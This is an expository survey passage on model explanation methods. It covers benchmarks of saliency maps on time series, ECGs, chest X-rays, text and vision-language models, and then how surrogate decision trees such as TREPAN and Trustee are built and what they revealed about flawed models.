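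In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested saliency maps on artificial series where they knew which cells held the signal. Each series was a grid of 50 measurements by 50 time steps, filled with values from one of seven random processes. In a chosen block of cells, they typically added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They combined the seven processes with ten designs, which varied the block's size, position and movement, to make 70 data sets. They trained four networks: an LSTM, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward; an LSTM with added attention; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis; and a transformer. They applied ten saliency methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and versions of SHAP, to networks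 that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

Most maps found the right time steps but not the right measurements within them. If heart rate at 3 a.m. held the signal, a typical map would highlight everything the monitor recorded at 3 a.m. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method, and on the LSTM no method was clearly better than a random ranking. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same grids to an ordinary image CNN, the maps separated informative cells from the rest. The maps were also readable when a TCN received one long series instead of many parallel ones. The problem seems to arise when a network handles time and measurements differently, although Ismail and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unknown.

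We can know where the signal is without knowing which parts of it a network uses. In some designs, more than a third of all cells were informative, and a network could classify well while ignoring many of them. A faithful map would leave out those cells too, so low recall is weak evidence against a method. Highlighting pure noise in the right time step is stronger evidence, because an accurate network is unlikely to rely on noise.

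Ismail and colleagues propose a repair that works with any saliency method. Let $R(X)$ be the map for a series $X$. Their method sets a whole time step $t$ to zero, recomputes the map and adds up how much all its values change. For time steps where the change is large enough, it does the same for each measurement $i$ separately. The new score is the product:

$$\Delta_t=\sum\big|R(X)-R(X_{\setminus t})\big|,\qquad \Delta_{i,t}=\sum\big|R(X)-R(X_{\setminus i,t})\big|,\qquad R^{\text{new}}_{i,t}=\Delta_t\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

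With plain gradients on a TCN, this method raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed block and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. These gains are real, but a perfect map would score 1. The method also takes a lot of computation. If ten of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, it needs 550 extra maps to produce one.

Balestra and colleagues tested whether saliency maps are consistent, which is a weaker requirement than being correct. They placed the same stretch of signal early, in the middle or late in a larger frame of noise, and checked whether the map ranked the signal's cells in the same order each time. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. On a set of power-demand records, integrated gradients scored 0.85 with an LSTM but 0.06 with a TCN and 0.03 with a transformer. The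 LSTM's high score does not mean its maps are correct, and LSTM maps did badly in the 2020 benchmark. An incorrect map that always favours later time steps would also score high, because it would rank the cells consistently wherever the signal was.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers have underrated the older methods. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that common tests for time series remove all the top-ranked points at once, which lets opposite effects cancel. Suppose removing one point lowers a prediction by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3. Removing both changes nothing, so a map that correctly ranks them first scores zero, while a map that picks two points that each change the prediction by 0.1 in the same direction scores 0.2. Their alternative removes points one by one and adds up the absolute changes, which gives the first map 0.6 and the second 0.2. On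 predictions of death in intensive care, integrated gradients, an older method, scored 0.342 by this measure, compared with 0.204, 0.013 and 0.027 for three methods designed for time series.

The new measure is also biased, because it gives higher scores to any ordering that makes the prediction swing back and forth. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method could inflate its score by alternating positive and negative points. Their improved version of integrated gradients scored 0.366, within the margin of error of the original. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that a method from image research must fail on time series.

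### Heartbeats and the flat line

A neutral value is hard to find in an electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, because some diagnoses depend on the nearly flat stretches of the signal. These stretches lie between the parts of each heartbeat: a small P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex and a rounded T wave. In atrioventricular (AV) block, the PR interval, from the P wave to the spike, is too long. In ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, the ST segment after the spike sits too high or too low.

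For time series, the usual baseline for integrated gradients is zero, so a nearly flat stretch near zero gets almost no importance, just as black pixels do with a black baseline. This is a bigger problem for time series than for photographs, because a flat stretch can be the main evidence, while pure black pixels rarely are.

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Local Inspection*. They trained one CNN for each of four heart conditions, averaged the maps over many heartbeats, and calculated what share of the total importance fell where doctors should look according to clinical guidelines. The correlation column below shows how closely importance followed the height of the signal, averaged over the four conditions. SIGN is a modification that keeps only the sign of the input, so a tall spike no longer counts for more than a shallow wave.

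| Method | Correlation with signal height | AV block: share in PR interval | Ischaemia: share in ST segment | Left bundle branch block: share in QRS complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.00 | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 69.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| LRP | 0.67 | 50.4% | 4.6% | 93.9% |
| LRP with SIGN | 0.16 | 71.4% | 63.8% | 75.3% |

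LRP looks excellent for left bundle branch block, where the evidence is in the tall spike, but it almost entirely misses the ST segment. A hospital that tested it only on the first condition would not discover this failure. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than a random map on at least one condition. Signal height cannot fully explain why methods miss the ST segment, because the plain gradient, which hardly follows signal height, missed it too.

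Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested plausibility, not faithfulness. A CNN might detect ischaemia from some change in the spike that doctors ignore, and LRP would then be right. But we cannot tell whether 4.6% or 63.8% is the better figure for the same network until someone tests what happens when the ST segment changes.

The choice of software package can also affect a saliency map. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared five methods across packages on one ECG network. Four methods gave identical maps across packages when the settings matched, but integrated gradients gave systematically different ones.

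Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRAIL* that a stretch of signal has no natural "off" state, and that whatever researchers substitute for it often dominates the explanation. Their method divides a heartbeat into its named waves and removes a wave by generating a plausible replacement, so the network always receives something like a real heartbeat. The method then averages each wave's effect over combinations of present and absent waves, as SHAP does.

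GRAIL's measured faithfulness depends heavily on the test. On artificial signals, its score was 0.87 when the test also used generated replacements and −0.18 when it used a neutral filler. On real ECGs, the scores were 0.83 and 0.37. Like RISE on the wafer maps, GRAIL does better when the test removes evidence in the way the method assumes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between filling with zeros and filling with averages, and a larger effect from the number of segments. This weakens the claim that the filler matters most, but both fillers are fixed, so the comparison provides little evidence about generated ones.

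### Chest X-rays: a bad map or a bad model

A chest X-ray is still an image, so Grad-CAM runs on it without changes, but the resulting heatmap is harder to check. Anyone can see whether a heatmap covers a dog, while it takes a radiologist to judge whether one covers a collapsed lung.

The comparison uses CheXlocalize, a set of X-rays from Stanford. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and other radiologists marked the most representative point of each. The hit rate is calculated as in the pointing game, but with the radiologists' outlines instead of boxes. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) used these data to compare three common saliency methods, applied to a standard CNN, with a network they designed. The table gives hit rates for seven findings and the average for all ten.

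| Finding | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Consolidation | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
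| Lung lesion | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Average of ten findings | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Grad-CAM locates consolidation as well as the radiologists do, but consolidation is a hazy area that they also find hard to locate precisely. It does much worse on small or thin targets such as lesions and tubes, which a coarse map can easily miss. The figures for lesions and collapsed lungs rest on few cases. Size does not explain everything, because Grad-CAM also does worse on an enlarged heart, the biggest target. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that annotators mark the whole heart while networks use its edges, and a map that peaks on an edge can easily have its peak outside the annotators' outline.

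A low hit rate can occur because the map misrepresents the network or because the network really uses the wrong part of the picture. Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that detects fractures only from the letter "R" or "L" that technicians place on an X-ray. A faithful map of this network would highlight the letter and never score a hit, so it would rank below a useless map that highlights bones at random and sometimes hits a fracture.

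Their network helps to separate the two causes. It cuts the X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch without any information from the others, and averages the scores. If $z_i$ is the score of patch $i$ for some finding, the output is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the average into a probability. The patch scores are therefore an exact account of what each patch contributed. This costs little accuracy: on the ten findings, the network's AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the standard CNN. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Yet its hit rate is only 0.49, far below the radiologists' 0.81. For this network the gap cannot come from an unfaithful map at the level of patches. Much of it must come from what the network uses, or from the way the hit rate defines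 success. The same may well be true of other networks, so Grad-CAM's 0.38 is not a measure of its unfaithfulness.

Heatmaps are supposed to be good for finding models that rely on the wrong thing. In one X-ray that the networks wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, all four kinds of map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. This is strong evidence of a shortcut for the patch network, but weaker evidence for the other methods, which may highlight the tube simply because it is a conspicuous bright line.

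Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that worry in *Feature salience*, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of all pictures in a second, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first set learned to rely on the watermark, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer more common on dogs. A useful saliency method should give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

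For all five methods, whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark's area, while whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector. Some sensitivity to the watermark is legitimate even in networks that had not learned this association, since a network may have to discount the mark to recognise what is beneath it. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the scores, and their five methods (deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP) did not include Grad-CAM. But for these methods, a highlighted watermark or tube is poor evidence that the model has learned a shortcut.

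A more practical question for doctors is whether an odd-looking map signals a wrong diagnosis. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a CNN and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. The researchers scored the map for each flagged finding by dividing the share of its total saliency inside the chest by the share of the picture the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the picture and contains 80% of the total saliency, the score is 1.6.

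For the CNN, typical chest scores were about 1.6 for both correct and false flags. At the training hospital, the probability that a correct flag scored higher than a false one was 0.48, no better than chance. In Hanoi it was 0.62, still below the 0.69 for the model's own confidence. When Chapagai and colleagues combined the chest score with confidence, using a formula fitted at the training hospital, error detection in Hanoi got slightly worse. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A different mix of findings probably explains much of this reversal. The test is also coarse, since a map concentrated on the wrong lung would pass. Even so, a false flag usually comes with a map that looks sensible.

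A saliency map can also look sensible but fail a test. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that Grad-CAM's maps of chest X-rays looked more focused than those of integrated gradients. But when the classifier received only the highest-ranked parts of each picture, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below a random mask at 0.683.

### Words and attention weights

Readers can name a highlighted word in a text, just as they can name a highlighted object in a photograph. But words that belong together may not be next to each other. In "the food was not, as my brother had promised, good", the verdict depends on "not" and "good" jointly, and a separate score for each word cannot express that. Text also has no blank word to put in place of "not", and deleting "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence instead of removing information from it.

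In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the use of a language network's attention weights as a heatmap. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer and found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For many texts, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

The attention layer outputs a weighted average of the words' internal vectors, and in a recurrent network each vector already contains information about the surrounding words. Suppose three words would give "positive review" scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 if each received all the attention. Weights of 0.9, 0 and 0.1 give a score of 0.73, and so do weights of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The two heatmaps highlight different words even though the network's output is the same.

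Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this proves less than it seems to. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network fixed, so there was no reason to think any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, which was harder on some data sets than on others. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

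Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by explanation. The alternative weights show that attention alone does not determine the prediction, so a heatmap of weights cannot fully explain it. They do not show that the weights a network learned are irrelevant. Experiments have to establish how informative those weights are, and Abnar and Zuidema's poor result for raw attention on DistilBERT is discouraging.

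### Tables

The clerk's loan application is a row of four values. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so neighbouring values don't form a region and Grad-CAM has no spatial grid to use. Methods based on gradients at the input still run if the bank uses a neural network, but their output is better drawn as four bars than as a heatmap. The bars are easy to read because every column has a name.

A saliency map for tabular data can change with the neutral value against which each input is compared. Suppose the network's score rises by 0.001 for each unit of income, and the applicant, a clerk, earns 800. Income contributes +0.8 compared with an income of zero, but −0.7 compared with an average income of 1,500. One chart would show income as the best thing about the application and the other as a reason for refusal, although the network and the clerk are the same. A neutral value for job is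 even harder to handle, because software usually codes job as a set of zeros and ones. The path that integrated gradients follows from "employer" to "clerk" therefore passes through an impossible applicant who is half of each.

Replacing a value with one drawn from other applicants avoids impossible values such as half a clerk, but it can produce unlikely combinations such as a 22-year-old pensioner. Drawing only from similar applicants avoids those combinations, but then a column the model never uses can be scored as important because it shares information with another column. Menadjiev and colleagues face the same choice with patients' age and sex, which GRAIL scores on the same scale as the waves of the heartbeat. By default they draw missing values from healthy patients, so each score describes a departure from normal. A bank could similarly compare the clerk with applicants whose loans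 it granted. That comparison would not be neutral, but the clerk would at least know which group it used.

### Models that answer in sentences

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An image classifier has one score for "dog", but a 20-token answer involves 20 successive predictions, each with its own scores. Someone must therefore choose which token to explain, or how to combine the scores across tokens, before there is a single $S_c(x)$ to explain.

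Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, draw one map per token and add the maps together. For an image patch $p$, they sum its direct contributions to the chosen token over all layers $l$ and attention heads $h$:

$$c_p=\sum_{l,h}\alpha_p^{l,h}\,\big(W^{l,h}x_p^{l}\big)^{\top}e$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the attention weight on the patch, $x_p$ is the patch's internal vector, $W$ is the transformation that the head applies to it, and $e$ is the vector of output weights for the token. Unlike a map of raw attention, this measure reflects what the patch contains as well as how much weight it receives. Tokens such as "of" depend little on the picture, so they add little to the total.

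The researchers tested the maps on 1,000 captioned photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. They deleted or restored the highest-ranked pixels and measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer, on a scale where a blank picture scores 0 and the full picture scores 100.

| Method | After deleting the top 15% (lower is better) | After restoring the top 30% (higher is better) |
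|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.4 | 28.0 |
| Raw attention | 78.9 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 71.6 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| Gong and colleagues | 59.5 | 45.2 |

AttnLRP, an earlier method, carries over well and does slightly better when pixels are restored, while Grad-CAM carries over badly. However, a blank picture is a poor baseline, because on a second set of photographs, restoring the top 5% of pixels made the answer less likely than leaving the picture blank, whichever method chose the pixels.

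When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the picture may influence the answer mainly through that reasoning. To map this indirect influence, Gong and colleagues multiply the attention from picture to reasoning by the attention from reasoning to answer, much as rollout multiplies attention across layers. The resulting map omits any direct influence of the picture on the answer.

Gong and colleagues then use the maps for training, rewarding the model when more of the map's total falls inside a box that a person drew around the relevant part of the picture. They describe the result as more faithful reasoning and also report better answers. But agreement with a person's box shows only that the map is plausible. The map leaves out indirect contributions, so the model could in principle earn the reward by changing only the part of its computation that the map measures. After such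 training, a well-placed heatmap is weaker evidence that the model used the highlighted region.

### Undefined, unfaithful or unreadable

The complaint that heatmaps do not generalise beyond photographs covers problems with different remedies. Grad-CAM is undefined for a loan table, so users can switch to a method that applies. A heatmap for a caption is undefined until someone chooses which token to explain, and users can state their choice.

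Researchers have shown fewer saliency maps to be unfaithful than the poor scores suggest. The ECG and X-ray comparisons mostly measure how far the maps differ from expert opinion, so a model that ignores expert opinion would score just as poorly even if its map were perfectly faithful. The watermark experiment is better evidence because it changed what the networks had learned, and the maps barely changed. It used photographs, so these methods have trouble with conspicuous features even without a change in the kind of data.

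A faithful map can also be uninformative. The patch scores in MedicalPatchNet add up exactly to the network's decision, but they do not show what the network detected inside a patch. For an ECG, Menadjiev and colleagues give the example of an explanation that "sample 137 was important". That may be true, but cardiologists think in waves and intervals. Adding up the scores within each wave would make the map readable without changing the network, if someone knows where the waves begin and end.

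## How a surrogate decision tree is built from an opaque model

The usual way of building a surrogate tree is model-agnostic, so it works for a neural network as well as for a random forest. However, a person can follow the tree's questions only if each input means something by itself, as income does but the brightness of a single pixel does not. Surrogate trees therefore suit tables better than photographs.

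### The basic recipe

For the bank in the earlier example, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as the loan applications of the past two years.
2. Run the model on each application and record its decision. Whether the applicant repaid plays no role.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts the recorded decisions.
4. Prune the tree until a person can read it.
5. Measure fidelity on fresh applications that had no part in steps 3 and 4.

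Ordinary tree-growing software can carry out step 3. CART (classification and regression trees), a standard algorithm from 1984, picks one question at a time and looks for the one that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, equals

$$1-\sum_y p_y^2$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the group that receives decision $y$ from the model. Suppose the model denies 50 of 100 applicants, which gives an impurity of 0.5. Asking whether income exceeds 900 produces two groups of 50, with 45 denials in one and 5 in the other. Each group has an impurity of 0.18, so the question gains 0.32. If asking about a car produces groups with 30 and 20 denials, the impurity falls only to 0.48, a gain of 0.02. CART would therefore start with income and then repeat the search within each group.

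This plain version is often good enough, according to *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), a guide for practitioners. The guide also warns that few theoretical guarantees connect the tree to the model, so users should always report an error measure with it. (Some methods do compress a model without altering its behaviour, as Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note in their survey, but the recipe above comes with no such promise.)

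Questions lower in the tree are less reliable because each split leaves fewer applications to choose the next question from. With 400 applications, five successive even splits leave about 12 in each leaf, and a question chosen from so few cases may reflect little more than chance. Someone building a tree to predict repayment mostly has to wait for more borrowers to repay or default. But a surrogate tree is trained on the model's outputs, so its builder can invent as many more applicants as needed and use the model to label them.

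### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm based on this idea. Like the basic method, TREPAN starts by replacing the training labels with the network's predictions. It differs from CART in how it gets its data, the kind of test it uses to split the data, and which part of the tree it extends first.

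TREPAN requires a minimum number of cases at a node, 1,000 in the first experiments, before it chooses a question there. Suppose only 40 past applicants reach a node for clerks aged 25 or younger. The program generates 960 more such clerks and uses the network to classify them. It draws each remaining column's value at random from that column's distribution in the training data. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes a refinement. If the people who reach a node differ clearly from the rest, the program re-estimates the distributions from those people alone.

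The questions can combine several conditions in the form "do at least $m$ of these $n$ hold?", such as "do at least two of these three hold: aged 25 or younger, clerk, no car?". A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five questions to express this. To build a combined question, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as the question separates the network's answers better.

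CART's order of work makes no difference to the final tree, but TREPAN has a size limit and may run out of questions. It therefore extends the node $N$ with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(N)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(N)\big)$$

Reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is measured only on those cases. If 40% of applicants reach a node and the tree matches the model on 95% of them, the node scores 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. If only 10% reach another node but the tree matches the model on just 70% of them, that node scores 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 and comes first.

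A node becomes a leaf once enough cases there have all received the same answer from the network. By Craven's formula, 52 identical answers give 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases at the node share that answer. The tree also stops growing when it reaches its size limit, which was 15 questions in the first experiments and 31 in Craven's thesis.

The thesis reports the following averages for six tasks. Craven chose tasks on which networks predicted better than ordinary decision trees, since otherwise there would be little reason to use a network and then explain it.

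| Task | Fidelity | Questions in the tree | Conditions listed in those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |
| Heart disease | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Stress in English words | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Faults in telephone lines | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Promoters (switches for genes) in DNA | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |

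These are good results for trees of this size. The telephone model was a set of 20 networks with about 10,800 adjustable numbers, and a tree with nine or ten questions matched its answer in nine cases out of ten. But there is more to read in a tree than the number of questions suggests. On the promoter task, the average question listed nine conditions, and few readers could keep track of which five or six of them a given DNA sequence satisfied. Craven argues that the trees are generally as comprehensible as ordinary ones. That seems fair for heart disease but doubtful for promoters, where an ordinary tree had seven questions with one condition each.

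Disagreements between the tree and the network can mean different things, as two further cases show. In a simulated ten-storey building, a network controlled whether an elevator stopped at the next floor or continued. A tree with four questions gave the same output in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Nearly all the disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so the tree reproduced the network's choice when one option was rated clearly higher. A network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark was harder to copy. A tree with one question reached close to 80% fidelity, and adding more questions hardly improved it. Most of the network's predictions were near zero, where a slight change reverses the predicted direction.

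### When querying helps

Craven also measured what each part of TREPAN contributes by switching it off. Without invented cases, fidelity dropped on heart disease, word stress and promoters. On heart disease and promoters, trees grown on the training data alone often got worse as they grew larger, as one would expect if their lower questions were based on only a few examples. Invented cases made little difference on protein-coding DNA, probably because 20,000 real examples were already enough. The same was true of the voting records, although there were only 435, so a small data set does not always need invented cases.

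On the telephone task, queries lowered fidelity considerably. The measurements depend on one another, but TREPAN draws each column separately, which can produce combinations as unlikely as the 22-year-old pensioner in the previous section. The tree's questions then dealt with cases that never occur. Drawing values uniformly across their whole range lowered fidelity far more. An invented case therefore helps only if it resembles the cases on which the surrogate has to agree with the model, and this resemblance matters more than the number of queries.

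Two other features of TREPAN, re-estimating the distributions at individual nodes and extending the worst node first, had almost no effect on fidelity. Extending the worst node first does, however, let the user stop growing the tree at exactly the size they want. The combined questions raised fidelity on most tasks for a given number of questions.

### Sampling inside each branch

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, went further in making the invented cases realistic. Their method describes the training data as a mixture of $K$ groups, where each group has its own average and spread for every input:

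$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\phi_j\prod_{i}\mathcal N(x_i;\mu_{ji},\sigma_{ji})$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the share of group $j$, and $\mathcal N$ is the bell curve with mean $\mu_{ji}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. Inputs vary independently within a group but not across the whole mixture. If students form one group and mid-career workers another, the method can represent that young applicants tend to have low incomes.

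A branch of the tree restricts each input to a range. To sample from a branch, the method adjusts each group's share according to how much of the group falls within those ranges, then draws values from the part of each bell curve inside them. Suppose students and mid-career workers each make up half of all applicants, and 90% of the students but only 10% of the workers are 25 or younger. In the branch for applicants aged 25 or younger, 90% of the invented applicants will be students, with students' incomes.

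An older procedure for growing "born-again" trees drew cases from the whole distribution and discarded those that did not reach the branch. If one applicant in 1,000 reaches a branch, getting 1,000 usable cases this way takes about a million draws. Drawing only from within the branch takes 1,000 draws, so splits at the bottom of the tree can be chosen using as much data as the split at the top.

Bastani and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for their method. Let $T^*$ be the tree that the same question-by-question procedure would produce with unlimited samples, and $\hat T$ the tree it produces with $n$ samples per question. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, a large enough $n$ ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

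$$P_{x\sim p}\big[\hat T(x)=T^*(x)\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The theorem requires only mild conditions, namely a bounded range of inputs and no exact ties between candidate questions. But it concerns agreement between two trees of the same size, and $T^*$ may itself be a poor copy of the model. More samples remove the error due to chance but not the error due to having too few questions. The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn from the estimated mixture, which may differ from the bank's real applicants.

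Bastani and colleagues tested the method on two main tasks, predicting diabetes and balancing a pole on a cart. It had higher fidelity than both CART and the born-again procedure at every tree size they tried. They also compared it with CART on a range of other data sets. The table gives fidelity as an F1 score on held-out cases, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Data set | Opaque model | Sampling inside branches | CART |
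|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569) | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer (569) | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology (366) | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology (366) | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (97) | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer (97) | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The method performed best in every comparison, but often by a margin that few users would notice. The largest gain came on the smallest data set, which fits the idea that queries make up for scarce data. However, the gain for the neural network on the same data was modest. These figures support the claim in the practitioners' guide that a plain tree often suffices.

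The diabetes tree shows what a global explanation can reveal. It had 31 nodes, or 15 questions, and imitated a random forest trained on the records of 404 patients. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned low risk to anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. Patients without such a diagnosis may simply not have been examined. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern existed in the data and in the forest as well as in the tree. If a clinic used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it might withdraw care from the very patients who had benefited from it. A list of the most influential inputs would have missed this, because none of the diagnoses involved ranked among the forest's top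 40. (The forest was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24, so this was a model with plenty to find.)

### Trustee and the network-security models

The strongest case for surrogate trees as a debugging tool comes from computer security. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues reproduced the high scores of published models that detect attacks or classify internet traffic, then extracted a tree from each model. They used their tool, Trustee (2022), to look for shortcuts, patterns that separate the classes in one data set but have little to do with the task.

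Trustee grows a CART tree on a random sample of the existing data, typically 30%, without generating new inputs. It then finds the held-out cases on which the tree and the model disagree, and adds copies of them to the pool with the model's labels, so that later trees give them more weight. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the $k$ branches that handle the most cases, with $k=10$ as a suggested starting point. It repeats this process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. For the largest of the three trees below, adding these copies made the tree about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by two or three percentage points.

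| Task | Opaque model | Questions before pruning | Fidelity (F1) | Fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise traffic from a virtual private network (VPN) | CNN | 3 | 1.00 | The two classes had different file formats |
| Recognise 13 kinds of attack | Random forest | 449 | 0.99 | All examples of one attack shared a quirk of how they were recorded |
| Recognise attacks from raw bits | Automatically selected model | Up to 23 | 0.999 | The model could tell which machine had sent the traffic |

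The VPN model received the first 784 bytes of each recording. Its surrogate tree used only three of them and reproduced all of the model's decisions on the test cases. Jacobs and colleagues checked what those bytes meant and found that ordinary traffic always began with an Ethernet header, which contains hardware addresses, while about 90% of the VPN traffic had no such header. The same byte position therefore held part of an address in ordinary traffic and a protocol number in most VPN traffic, neither of which indicates whether a connection is private.

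They then changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like ordinary traffic. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified all of the recordings, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. So a tree with perfect fidelity did not describe how the network reached its decisions. It did lead the researchers to the right part of the input, which contained many equivalent shortcuts the network could use.

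In the second case, the full tree was far too large to read, so Jacobs and colleagues kept three branches. These cover only about a fifth of the balanced training data, so the fidelity of 0.99 cannot describe them alone. The tree's first question used the size of the server's largest reply to identify Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. A second feature separated the attacks almost as well, because whoever recorded them had left every connection open. The researchers produced 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection, and the forest detected none of them. Here too the model's decisions depended on more than the tree showed, since the replies in the new attacks were about as large as before and the tree's first question should still have identified them.

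The third model used 4,480 features, most of them single bits from the first five packets of a connection. Its tree began with bits from a counter that limits how many routers a packet may pass through. This counter could separate attacks from harmless traffic in the training data because attacks came from outside the network, harmless traffic came from inside, and different operating systems start the counter at different values. Removing the counter and other prominent features did not solve the problem, because a retrained model still scored 0.990 using only bits from one optional part of the packet header. On real traffic from a university campus, the original model's average F1 score was 0.282, and it detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service connections.

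The trees made it easy to spot these serious faults in models that had looked almost perfect. Still, they may have revealed more about the data than about the models. A model that is right 99% of the time gives nearly the same labels as the data set, so a tree grown on the true labels would probably have found the same shortcuts. Jacobs and colleagues' comparison suggests the same, since choosing trees by accuracy instead of fidelity made no significant difference. Altering bytes, generating new attacks and collecting campus traffic tied the faults to the models, but this follow-up work required experts who knew what the bytes meant. Jacobs and colleagues also caution that the few models they could reproduce do not represent the field.

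Trustee's case studies cannot show how many faults a surrogate misses, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, addressed this by planting faults. They trained eight models on stroke patients' records, made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor, and had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 through queries alone. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program they had written for these kinds of flaw found all 24, so the language model's advantage was that nobody had to tell it what to look for. It also raised many false or trivial alarms, and of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check.

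The language model wrote its surrogates as formulas instead of trees. On average, they reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a 42-term formula fitted by conventional means. But the language model's typical formula had 128 terms, so, like the unpruned Trustee tree, it is a close copy that few people could read in full.

### Trees that imitate controllers

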